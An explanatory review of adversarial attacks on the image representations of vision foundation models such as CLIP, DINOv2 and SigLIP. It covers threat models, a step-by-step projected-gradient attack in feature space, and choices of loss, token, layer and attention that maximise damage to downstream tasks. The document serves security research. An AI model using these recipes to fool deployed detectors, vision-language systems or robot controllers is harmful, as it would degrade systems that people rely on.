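# How secure are the image representations of CLIP, DINO and other vision foundation models?

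## Which models are attacked, and what does it mean to attack a representation?

A vision foundation model is a large neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. A laboratory trains it once, on millions or billions of images, and other people use it to sort photographs, outline objects in street scenes, estimate distances, search image collections, or let a language model answer questions about a picture. The best-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Meta's DINO series.

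Researchers have known since 2013 that deliberate changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can cause a neural network to make mistakes. Most early attacks targeted one application at a time, looking for an image change that altered a particular classifier's output. Many applications now share one foundation model and the list of numbers it produces for each image. In a representation-level attack, the attacker ignores the individual applications and looks for an image change that moves this shared list of numbers far from its original values. Some papers call such attacks task-agnostic or downstream-agnostic.

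### Encoder, tokens and heads

The encoder, or backbone, is the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. In most current models it is a vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The network converts each patch into a vector, adds one more vector that belongs to no patch, and passes all 257 through a stack of layers that mix information between them. The output is one class token, which represents the whole image, and 256 patch tokens, one for each patch. These output vectors are the representation, also called "features" or an "embedding".

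A model's name gives its size and patch size, so ViT-S/14 is the small version with 14-pixel patches. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, list it at about 21 million weights and 384 numbers per token. The base version (ViT-B) has 85 million weights and 768 numbers per token, the large version (ViT-L) has 303 million and 1,024, the huge version (ViT-H) has 630 million and 1,280, and the giant versions (ViT-G) have more than a billion weights.

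To use features for a task, an engineer adds a head, a small model that turns them into the task's answer. The head can be as small as a single linear layer (a linear probe), which *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses for every task. For classification, the layer takes the class token as input. For segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, it takes the patch tokens, and for depth estimation it takes each patch token joined to the class token. A linear layer that sorts 384 features into 20 categories has about 7,700 weights, while the encoder that produces the features has 21 million.

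The encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to features $z = f(x)$, and the head $g$ maps the features to an answer $g(z)$. The engineer often trains only $g$ and keeps the encoder "frozen", which means leaving the weights of $f$ as downloaded.

### One encoder under many applications

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the report on the newest model in Meta's DINO series, presents running several tasks from one pass through a frozen encoder as a design goal. This saves computation, which matters most on small devices, but sharing the encoder also concentrates the risk. If an altered image $x'$ makes $f(x')$ land far from $f(x)$, every downstream head receives the wrong input and has no other information about the image. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the shared backbone "a single point of failure", and *Beyond Classification* (2025) also describes how one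 perturbation spreads across several tasks.

Vision foundation models are used for much more than sorting photos. PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, pairs a frozen image encoder called SigLIP with a language model. Belousov and colleagues point out that retraining the encoder to harden it would require retraining the whole system, because the language model has learned to use that encoder's particular features. OpenVLA, which turns camera images into robot movements, contains both DINOv2 and SigLIP. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) attacks these two encoders and cites an earlier result in which image changes of at most 16 brightness steps out of 255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from above 95% to below 5%. Pathology has its own foundation models for tissue slides. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025)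 computes a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for every image, on one such model and tests it on seven. In factory inspection, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacks and defends DINOv2-based detectors of faulty parts.

### How the encoders learn

Encoders with the same architecture can be trained in very different ways, and much of the literature is about whether the training method affects how easily an attacker can change their features. Training always means lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does at some artificial task. These tasks fall into a few families.

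**Image and text.** CLIP trains on images with captions. An image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $u_i$, a text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $v_j$, both of length one, and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$ measures their similarity, with $\tau$ a learned scale. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

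averaged with the same expression in which captions and images change places. Raising the numerator pulls each image towards its own caption; lowering the denominator pushes it away from all the other captions in the batch. This pulling and pushing is what "contrastive" means. SigLIP drops the competition within the batch and treats each of the $N^2$ pairs as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log\left(1+e^{-y_{ij}(s_{ij}+b)}\right)$$

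where $y_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset.

**Contrastive training on images alone.** SimCLR needs no captions. It randomly crops and recolours each image twice, then applies the first formula to the two views instead of to an image and its caption. Training makes the features of two views more similar if they come from the same image and less similar if they don't. MoCo does nearly the same but takes its non-matching examples from a queue of features from earlier batches, so the batch can stay small.

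**Self-distillation.** DINO also starts from two views, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but has no repelling term. It runs two copies of the network. The student receives one view and the teacher the other, each outputs a probability distribution over a long list of unnamed categories, and the student learns to match the teacher:

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} P_t^{(k)}(x_2)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(x_1)$$

Gradient descent updates only the student's weights. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that this helps keep both networks from giving every image the same output.

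DINOv2 keeps this loss, adds a masked-patch loss and trains on a larger curated collection of images. Meta trained the giant version and then distilled it into the smaller ones. DINOv3 scales the DINOv2 recipe up to 7 billion weights. At that scale the patch tokens deteriorate over long training runs, so Siméoni and colleagues add a loss term called Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the network, from before the deterioration. They also distil the resulting model into ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L versions and into convolutional networks.

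**Masked prediction.** MAE hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_p$ the true pixels of patch $p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ the reconstruction, the loss is the mean of $\|\hat{x}_p - x_p\|^2$ over $M$. I-JEPA is given one visible block of the image and predicts the features that a teacher network computes for other blocks, rather than their pixels.

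**Mixtures.** iBOT adds a second loss to DINO's, with the same form but applied to the patch tokens. The student receives an image with some patches masked, and at each masked position it has to match the teacher's output at that position for the full image. MSN gives the student a partly masked view and the teacher an unmasked one, and compares only their image-level outputs, with no reconstruction. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use a masked-patch loss, so strictly they belong here too.

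Contrastive and self-supervised models are overlapping categories, so asking which kind is easier to attack can be misleading. SimCLR is both. CLIP is contrastive but learns from captions that people wrote, so it is not self-supervised in the usual sense, and Siméoni and colleagues classify it as weakly supervised. DINO is self-supervised but not contrastive, although some authors loosely call it contrastive because, like SimCLR, it matches two views of an image.

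One comparison is between contrastive models (SimCLR and MoCo) and non-contrastive models (DINO and MAE), all trained on images alone. A second, between CLIP and DINO, is harder to interpret because the two differ in their use of captions and a repelling term, and also in data and scale. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) has this problem even with closely related models. In its tests, SigLIP gave results similar to those of the ordinary CLIP encoders and unlike those of the hardened ones, but it differs from the CLIP encoders in objective, scale and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

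### Which models researchers have attacked

The work on attacking foundation models is recent. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley of the US Air Force Research Laboratory attacked CLIP, DINOv2 and SWAG, a Meta model trained on hashtags, in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (2023). They cite an earlier attack on publicly downloadable encoders, including SimCLR, MAE and CLIP, that assumed the victim would later fine-tune the model. The number of studies rose sharply in 2025. Two papers from that year concentrate on CLIP. *VEAttack* targets the CLIP encoder inside vision-language models, and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* targets the transformer structure itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares training methods on both vision transformers and the older convolutional ResNets. Musso,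 Battocchio and colleagues attack detectors of AI-generated images in *Backbone is All You Need* (2026).

| Study | Year | Encoders attacked | Sizes or setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues | 2023 | CLIP, DINOv2, SWAG | ViT and ConvNeXt backbones |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | 2024 | DINO, DINOv2 | DINO: ViT-B/16; DINOv2: ViT-S/14, ViT-B/14 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | 2025 | DINOv2, DINO, MSN, iBOT, CAE, MAE, I-JEPA (18 models); also CLIP, SigLIP, SAM | The 18: ViT-S to ViT-G, 21 million to 1.1 billion weights; SAM: ViT-H |
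| *VEAttack* | 2025 | CLIP | Inside vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* | 2025 | CLIP and other ViTs | Classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation, depth |
| *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* | 2025 | DINOv2 | ViT-S/14, ViT-B/14, ViT-L/14 |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self Supervised Learning in Vision* | 2025 | Several image-only self-supervised methods | ResNet and ViT backbones |
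| Musso and colleagues | 2026 | CLIP, DINOv2, Swin | 1,024 features per image |
| Belousov and colleagues | 2026 | DINOv2, SigLIP | DINOv2: mainly ViT-S/14; SigLIP: inside the 3-billion-weight PaliGemma |
| *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* | 2026 | Ordinary and hardened CLIP variants, SigLIP | Six encoders |

(CAE, in the third row, is a masked-prediction model that aligns the features of hidden and visible patches. SAM is Meta's Segment Anything Model. Swin is a transformer that Musso and colleagues include as a conventionally supervised point of comparison.)

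DINOv2 and CLIP each appear in six of the ten rows. The most obvious reason is that anyone can download them. Attacks of this kind need gradients, which require access to the weights, and both models have open weights in sizes that fit on one graphics card. The other reason is that attacks on them matter more. Inkawhich and colleagues found that, among the ten most downloaded zero-shot classification models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, in June 2023, a few were downloaded far more than the rest. Nearly all of those few were standard vision transformers from OpenAI or from LAION, a group that trains open copies of CLIP. DINOv2 has a similar position among models trained without captions. According to the DINOv3 report, it was the first of them to match or beat open copies of CLIP on a range of tasks.

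The table is incomplete. None of the 18 models that Pulfer and colleagues compare is an image-only contrastive model. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried SimCLR and the related SimSiam, but dropped both because their features were too poor for segmentation and depth estimation to begin with. That reason is sensible, but it means that the broadest comparisons across tasks don't cover the contrastive half of the first question above. The training data also differ. Four of the 18 models are DINOv2 models, which learned from a much larger collection than the ImageNet data used for the other 14, so a difference between DINOv2 and MAE may come from the data as easily as from the loss.

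Newer encoders have been studied even less. As of October 2026, no published attack on the representations of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, is easy to find, though one may exist under a title that names neither. The distilled DINOv3 models are about the size of the DINOv2 ones, so the same attack code should run on them with few changes. People are already building on the newer encoders. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes FOX, a detector of synthetic images, and finds DINOv3 a stronger basis for it than CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2. Its tests cover compression, downscaling, noise and blur, but not deliberate attacks.

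### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is close to an ordinary image $x$ but makes a system give a wrong output. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ sets how close it must be, usually by limiting the change to each colour value separately: $|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$ for each $i$. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker shift each red, green and blue value by at most 8 steps. Kowalczuk and colleagues and Musso and colleagues both use 8/255, while Belousov and colleagues allow only 3/255. Comparing results at different budgets requires some care.

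Within the budget, an untargeted attack only moves the features away from where they started, while a targeted attack moves them to a chosen place, such as the features of another image. Inkawhich and colleagues use both against out-of-distribution detectors, which reject images unlike anything the application is meant to handle. Their untargeted attack pushes a normal photograph's features away from their starting point, so the detector rejects the photograph and the system silently misses something real. Their targeted attack starts from random noise and steers its features towards CLIP's text vector for a class name, so the system accepts the noise as, for example, an aeroplane. The targeted attack needs one class name and no training images.

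Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target computes the change on an available surrogate model and hopes that it also works on the target. "Grey-box" attacks fall between white-box and black-box, but definitions vary. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) uses the term for an attacker who does not know the target's architecture and trains a surrogate on the available data. Musso and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the exact encoder but not the head.

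Most representation-level attacks assume this last situation, with white-box access to the encoder and no knowledge of the head. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that this is realistic, and more so than white-box attacks on ordinary classifiers, because few organisations can train such models and many users download the same few. An attacker can therefore make a good guess at which encoder a company runs, and can attack several encoders at once in case the guess is wrong. Keeping the head secret would then protect only its 7,700 weights, not the encoder's 21 million. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) extends the argument to encoders that the victim has tuned. Across some 20,000 combinations of tuning method, model family, dataset and attack, attackers with little knowledge of the tuning came close to white-box results.

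Musso and colleagues measured how much knowing only the encoder helps an attacker. They attacked detectors that use a two-layer head on a frozen encoder to decide whether an image is real or generated. They tested on 9,000 synthetic images from nine generators and 1,000 real photographs, and counted an attack as a success only if the detector had classified the image correctly before it. Moving the encoder's features away from the original, with no model of the head, fooled the CLIP detector on 50% of the images, the Swin detector on 51% and the DINOv2 detector on 28%. Success rose to 100%, 99% and 56% when the attacker also used a substitute head to guide the attack. This head was trained on the same real and fake images as the detector, so the attacker knew the training data as well as the encoder. These rates are close to the white-box results, which were 100% for CLIP and Swin and 62%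 for DINOv2.

A large displacement of the features is likely to do damage but does not guarantee it, because the effect depends on which directions the head ignores. A linear head with 20 outputs on 384 features ignores at least 364 independent directions in feature space, and moving the features along those does not change its output. A head for a question as narrow as real-or-fake ignores even more. The phrase "single point of failure" is therefore right about where the weakness lies, but too strong if it means that any displacement breaks every task.

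All of these attacks target a model that has finished training. A separate literature covers poisoning, in which the attacker plants bad examples in the training data, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers built into the weights.

### Robustness is not security

Foundation models have a reputation for being robust, and they deserve it for ordinary degradation such as compression, blur, rotation or a change of contrast. Pulfer and colleagues reserve the word "robustness" for how well a system withstands this kind of degradation, and use "security" for how well it withstands changes that an adversary designs to do harm. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. Gupta and Passerone, for instance, use "robustness" for both, and "adversarial robustness" is the common name for what Pulfer and colleagues call security.

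Their experiment shows why it is worth keeping. They froze a DINOv2 ViT-S, trained heads for classification and segmentation on PascalVOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and then altered the test images in a dozen ways. Classification accuracy was 96.3% on clean images, 95.8% after JPEG compression at quality 50, 96.3% after conversion to grey, and 95.3% after doubling the brightness. The most damaging ordinary change was turning the image upside down, which lowered accuracy to 87.9%. A task-specific attack, computed through the classification head, lowered it to 0.0%. The segmentation score (overlap with the correct outlines, out of 100) fell from 81.4 to 81.2 after compression and to 11.8 under attack.

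Pulfer and colleagues limited the attack's average distortion to about 1% of the brightness range (40 dB in PSNR, the usual measure of image quality). Doubling the brightness changes most pixels by many times that, so the amount of change is evidently the wrong thing to look at.

In a toy example, a single feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, $z = \sum_i w_i x_i$. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. The weights all have the same size, some positive and some negative, and their squares add up to one, so each weight is $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, or about ±0.0026.

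An attacker with the budget $\epsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.0314$ raises every input whose weight is positive and lowers every input whose weight is negative, always by the full $\epsilon$. Each input contributes $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$, a tiny amount, but all 150,528 contributions have the same sign. The feature moves by

$$n \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n}} = \epsilon\sqrt{n} \approx 0.0314 \times 388 \approx 12.2$$

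Suppose the attack is replaced by random noise that is uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ and independent for each input. The contributions are about as large as before, but they have random signs and nearly cancel. The feature's change has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.018$. The attack moves the feature $\sqrt{3n} = 672$ times as far as this standard deviation.

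The budget cancels out of that ratio, so a stricter limit weakens the attack and the noise by the same factor. The ratio depends on the number of inputs, and for a square colour image it equals three times the side length, which gives 96 for the 32-pixel thumbnails of older experiments and 672 here. The two changes are not very different in overall size, with Euclidean lengths of 12.2 for the attack and 7.0 for the noise, but they differ in direction.

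Whether a shift of 12.2 does any harm depends on how much the feature varies between ordinary pictures. If all the weights are positive, the feature measures average brightness, and two photographs whose average brightness differs by a tenth of the range are already 39 apart. The attack then only brightens the image slightly, which should not affect the output of any sensible head. If the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, neighbouring pixels in a natural photograph almost cancel, so the feature stays near zero for nearly every real image and a shift of 12.2 takes it far outside the range the head was trained on. By this reasoning, an encoder is vulnerable to the extent that it relies on fine patterns that ordinary photographs barely contain.

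A real encoder behaves roughly like a weighted sum over a small enough change, and the gradient gives the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues begin their attack by adding the same uniform noise as in the example, at the full 8/255, which by the arithmetic above should do very little. They then take 20 steps, recomputing the gradient at each one.

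## How is an attack on the representation computed?

A representation-level attack looks for the image within the budget whose features lie farthest from the original's. No formula gives this image for a deep network, so attackers search for it in small steps, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for attacking classifiers. When PGD is used against an encoder, each step increases the distance between the two images' features instead of a classifier's error, so the attacker needs no head or labels.

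### Projected gradient descent in feature space

Kowalczuk and colleagues use the plainest version, which they call EmbedAttack. It works like this:

1. Run the clean image $x$ through the encoder and store its features $f(x)$.
2. Add random noise between −8/255 and 8/255 to every colour value. This gives the first altered image, $x^{(0)}$.
3. Run the altered image through the encoder and compute the distance $D$ between its features and the stored ones.
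4. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the pixels. This uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
5. Move every colour value by 2/255 in whichever direction increases $D$.
6. Pull any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. This is the "projection".
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been 20 steps.

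Steps 3 to 6 fit in one line, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x^{(t)}} D\big(f(x^{(t)}), f(x)\big)\right)$$

The loop uses only the sign of the gradient, so every colour value moves by the same amount, however weakly it affects the features. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) prints nearly the same loop for an attack on CLIP, with a second clip that keeps colour values between 0 and 255. The loop still produces fractional values, which an ordinary image file can't store, so Pulfer and colleagues round their attacked images, save them as PNG files and reload them before testing.

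The noise in step 2 looks like a detail, but the attack needs it. At the clean image the distance is zero, its smallest possible value. The squared distance is flat there, like the bottom of a bowl, and the plain distance has a sharp point, like the tip of a cone. In neither case does the gradient give a direction to follow. After a small random change $\delta_0$, the features have moved by about $J\delta_0$, where $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, and half the squared distance has the gradient

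$$J^{\top}J\,\delta_0$$

Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ enlarges the parts of the noise that the encoder is sensitive to and shrinks the rest, so even the first gradient points in a damaging direction.

In the earlier example of a feature that is a weighted sum of 150,528 inputs, the noise shifts the feature by only about 0.018, but this determines whether the attack pushes the feature up or down. Each step then moves every input by 2/255 in the direction that increases this shift, until the input reaches its limit. An input that starts at the wrong end of the range from −8/255 to 8/255 takes eight steps to cross it, so after eight steps the feature has reached its maximum shift of 12.2. The remaining 12 steps change nothing in this example, but they are useful in a real encoder because the gradient changes direction as the image changes.

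Pulfer and colleagues print an algorithm that starts from the clean image, so by the argument above it should never move. They do not mention a random start, yet their attack clearly works, so either their program does something that the printed algorithm omits or rounding errors move it off the clean image. Rounding errors would be enough if the program uses only the gradient's sign, as standard PGD does, because even a gradient of a billionth then produces a full-sized step. But the printed update uses the gradient itself, so a rounding error would produce only a negligible step.

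Their settings also change the image less than the stated limit of 8/255 suggests. They take 50 steps of 0.0004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With sign steps, no colour value can move by more than 0.02, or about 5/255, so the attack never reaches the limit. They compare attacks at 40 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 2.55/255. An attack that changed every value by 8/255 would measure about 30 dB.

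All of this describes an untargeted attack. A targeted attack uses the same loop but replaces the stored features with those of a target image $x_t$ and moves the pixels so that the distance shrinks:

$$\min_{x'} D\big(f(x'), f(x_t)\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad \max_{x'} D\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)$$

A targeted attack needs no random start, because the clean image is normally far from the target and the gradient at that image is not zero. Pulfer and colleagues define both targeted and untargeted attacks but test only untargeted ones.

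### Distance or angle

EmbedAttack uses the ordinary Euclidean distance, $D = \|f(x') - f(x)\|_2$. The main alternative is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two feature vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Doubling every feature produces a large Euclidean distance from the original vector but leaves the cosine at 1. CLIP compares images with captions by angle alone, so a change in length doesn't affect the comparison, whereas the output of a linear head on DINOv2 does depend on length.

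Pulfer and colleagues attack the angle, but first subtract the average features $\mu$ of a set of training images:

$$L = \cos\big(f(x')-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

The attacker makes $L$ as small as possible. Suppose an encoder has two features, and the first is close to 10 for every photograph, so that $\mu = (10, 0)$. The clean image has the features $(10, 1)$ and the attacked image $(10, -1)$. The plain cosine similarity is

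$$\frac{10\cdot 10 + 1\cdot(-1)}{101} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

which suggests that almost nothing has happened. After centring, the vectors are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and the similarity is −1. The attack has completely reversed the only feature that distinguishes one photograph from another, and only the centred version registers this.

In practice centring matters much less than in the example. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered accuracy after the attack from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2, from 5.6% to 5.4% for DINO, from 10.4% to 9.9% for MSN and from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, all at ViT-B size. It made much difference only for MAE. Pulfer and colleagues single out DINO's ViT-B as a model whose average features lie far from zero, yet centring barely strengthened the attack on it, so a large offset does not by itself make centring important.

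This is probably because the example has only two features, too few to be realistic. For small displacements, a cosine ignores movement along the direction of the stored vector and measures movement along all the others. Centring changes which direction it ignores. With two features, that direction is half of the space, but with 768 features, the centred and uncentred cosines measure nearly all the same movement until the displacement becomes large.

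### Token by token

A vision transformer outputs a vector for every patch, so an attacker who uses cosine similarity also has to decide how to combine them. One option is to join all the tokens of a layer into one long vector and compute a single cosine. Hu and colleagues instead compute a cosine for each token separately, in every layer, and add them up:

$$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{p}\cos\big(f_l^{\,p}(x'),\, f_l^{\,p}(x)\big)$$

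Here $f_l^{\,p}$ is the vector of token $p$ after layer $l$. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 and a 224-pixel image, there are 2,364 cosines, one for each of the 197 tokens at each of the 12 layers.

Joining the tokens into one vector causes a similar problem to using an uncentred average. If one token has length 10 and another has length 1, an attack that reverses only the short token lowers the cosine of the joined vector from 1 to just 0.98, because the long token contributes 100 of the vector's squared length of 101. The sum of the separate cosines drops from 2 to 0. Scoring the tokens separately therefore gives the attacker a reason to disturb every part of the picture, including those with short tokens.

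Hu and colleagues tested the two choices one at a time. They computed attacks on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and measured the damage to CAT-Seg, a segmentation model built on CLIP that scored 46.2 out of 100 on clean COCO-Stuff photographs. A Euclidean loss on the joined features reduced the score to 27.3. Switching to a cosine loss, still on joined features, lowered it by about 15 more points to 12.1, and treating the tokens separately lowered it by about another 8 to 4.2. When the attacked model was a convolutional CLIP encoder (ConvNeXt-L), the switch to cosine lowered the score from 39.1 to 24.6, but separating the positions lowered it by only about one more point.

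Hu and colleagues suspect that angles matter so much because CLIP was trained by comparing angles. When they repeated the comparison with an encoder of the same architecture trained on class labels, the gap between the Euclidean loss and the full token-by-token loss fell from 23 points to 11. This fits their explanation, but the two encoders were also trained on different data, which could also explain the smaller gap. The scores also come from complete downstream models, so they partly reflect how well an attack transfers from the encoder it was computed on.

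### Which tokens and which layer

Pulfer and colleagues tested more directly which tokens to attack, using DINOv2 itself with heads for PascalVOC. Kowalczuk and colleagues attack the class token to spoil classification and the patch tokens to spoil segmentation, which are the targets one would expect to work best.

Attacking the patch tokens harmed both classification and segmentation more than attacking the class token. On ViT-S, the class-token attack reduced classification accuracy to 7.9% and the segmentation score to 19.2, while the patch-token attack reduced them to 0.1% and 11.6. Attacking both together reduced them to 2.0% and 13.3, so adding the class token made the attack slightly weaker. The pattern was the same on ViT-B, where classification accuracy was 11.8% after the class-token attack and 0.0% after the patch-token attack.

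Pulfer and colleagues do not specify which tokens their classification head takes as input. If it uses the patch tokens as well as the class token, it is unsurprising that attacking the patch tokens reduces accuracy more. If it uses only the class token, it is odd that attacking the patch tokens does more harm than attacking the class token directly. In either case, how far an attack moves the class token is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. The class-token attack reduced the class token's cosine similarity with the original to −0.8 and left 7.5% accuracy in that run, while the patch-token attack reduced the similarity only to −0.3 and left 0.1% accuracy. Kowalczuk and colleagues used a class-token attack, so their results may understate how much a representation-level attack can reduce classification accuracy. On the STL10 photographs, for example, their attack left DINOv2 ViT-B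 with 20% accuracy, the highest for any encoder that they had not hardened against attack.

The attacker can also displace the features of an earlier layer and let the change propagate through the rest of the network. Pulfer and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of DINOv2 ViT-S. The table gives the classification accuracy after each attack, in per cent. Accuracy without an attack was 96.3%.

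| Layer attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 64.5 | 51.5 | 27.1 | 32.2 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 82.4 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 19.3 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Patch tokens | 49.9 | 56.6 | 18.7 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 38.5 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The late layers are the best targets, as expected, since the heads use the output of the last one. For the class token, layer 11 was slightly better than layer 12. But the damage doesn't grow steadily with depth. Attacking the class token at layer 3 left 27.1% accuracy, while attacking it at layer 6 did almost nothing, leaving 91.1%. Attacks on the patch tokens show a similar but smaller drop in effectiveness, and are weakest at layer 5.

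Pulfer and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but their measurements narrow it down a little. The change made at layer 6, in the middle of the network, largely fails to reach the output. After that attack, the class token at the output still had a similarity of 0.6 with the original, compared with 0.1 after the attack at layer 3. It is unclear why the later layers dampen a change at layer 6 but not one at layer 3.

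CLIP may behave differently. In tests on CAT-Seg, Hu and colleagues found that attacking only layer 6 of CLIP's ViT-B was still a strong attack, leaving a score of 10.2, compared with 4.2 when they attacked all layers. The two experiments are hard to compare because Hu and colleagues attacked all the tokens rather than one kind, allowed a larger distortion, took 250 steps, and randomly resized the image along the way so that the attack would not depend on one exact size. They also targeted a whole segmentation system rather than a linear head.

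Six of the seven scores they report for the last layer alone match, to two decimal places, those they report for an attack without random resizing, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Their results are therefore not reliable evidence that the middle of CLIP is a better target than the end.

Their practical advice to attack every token in every layer still holds despite this problem, because some downstream models take features from intermediate layers, and an attacker who doesn't know the application can't know which layers it uses. If the attacker knows that the victim uses only the last layer, as most linear probes do, the DINOv2 results suggest attacking that layer's patch tokens.

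### Attacking attention

All the losses so far displace features. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, go after the mechanism that produces them. In each layer of a transformer, every token gathers information from the other tokens, and a matrix $A$ of attention weights determines how much it takes from each. The weights in a row are positive and add up to one. If $A$ holds the weights for the clean image and $A'$ those for the altered one, the attacker makes this sum as small as possible:

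$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r=2}^{N}\sum_{c=2}^{N}A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

The index $h$ runs over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer, unrelated to task heads), $r$ over the tokens that gather information, and $c$ over the tokens that supply it. The sum starts at 2 to leave out the class token, which is token 1.

If a token gives three patches the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the attack changes nothing, the token contributes $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$ to the sum, before scaling. If the attack reverses the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the contribution falls to 0.18. The loss is therefore low when attention moves to patches that previously had little weight. It can also fall if attention moves to the class token, which the sum leaves out. Unlike a distance, this loss has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, because taking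 weight away from the most attended patch lowers it immediately. An attack on attention can therefore start without random noise.

Silva and colleagues attack the attention of the last layer because earlier layers worked slightly worse in preliminary tests. They combine this loss with the Euclidean distance between the clean and altered embeddings, and rescale the distance at every step so that both terms count equally. The printed formula adds the distance to the loss, so minimising it would pull the embeddings together. The text describes pushing them apart, and the results fit that description, so the missing minus sign is presumably an error only in the printed formula.

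Silva and colleagues' main finding is that whether it is better to attack the embedding or the attention depends on the task. With a ViT-B/16 and a budget of only 2/255, displacing the embedding changed the classification of 97.9% of ImageNetV2 photographs, compared with 86.4% for disrupting attention. The embedding attack also did more damage to retrieval, while the attention attack did more damage to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. For captions of COCO photographs, the CIDEr score, which measures similarity to captions written by people, fell from 1.29 to 0.19 under the embedding attack and to 0.08 under the attention attack. The combined loss was the most effective or close to it on most tasks. Silva and colleagues argue that classification needs only an overall summary of the image, while the other tasks depend on how its parts relate, which is information carried by attention.

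For segmentation and depth, a comparison with EmbedAttack weakens this conclusion. Kowalczuk and colleagues used it to displace the patch tokens of the same two DINOv2 sizes, on the same datasets and with the same budget of 8/255. On ADE20K segmentation, EmbedAttack lowered the score to about 1 out of 100 for ViT-S and 0 for ViT-B. The attention attack lowered it to 0.8 and 1.0, and the embedding attack of Silva and colleagues only to 2.6 and 4.4. For depth on ViT-S, EmbedAttack raised the error from 0.49 to 1.54, compared with 1.50 for the attention attack. On ViT-B, the error reached 1.29 with EmbedAttack, 1.35 with the attention attack and 1.07 with Silva and colleagues' embedding attack.

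The heads may not be identical, so small differences in the results mean little. Still, the attention attack seems to have outperformed a weak embedding attack, not embedding attacks in general. Silva and colleagues do not specify which tokens make up their embedding, and an image-level vector would be a poor choice for tasks that need a prediction for every pixel. There is no such cross-check for captioning.

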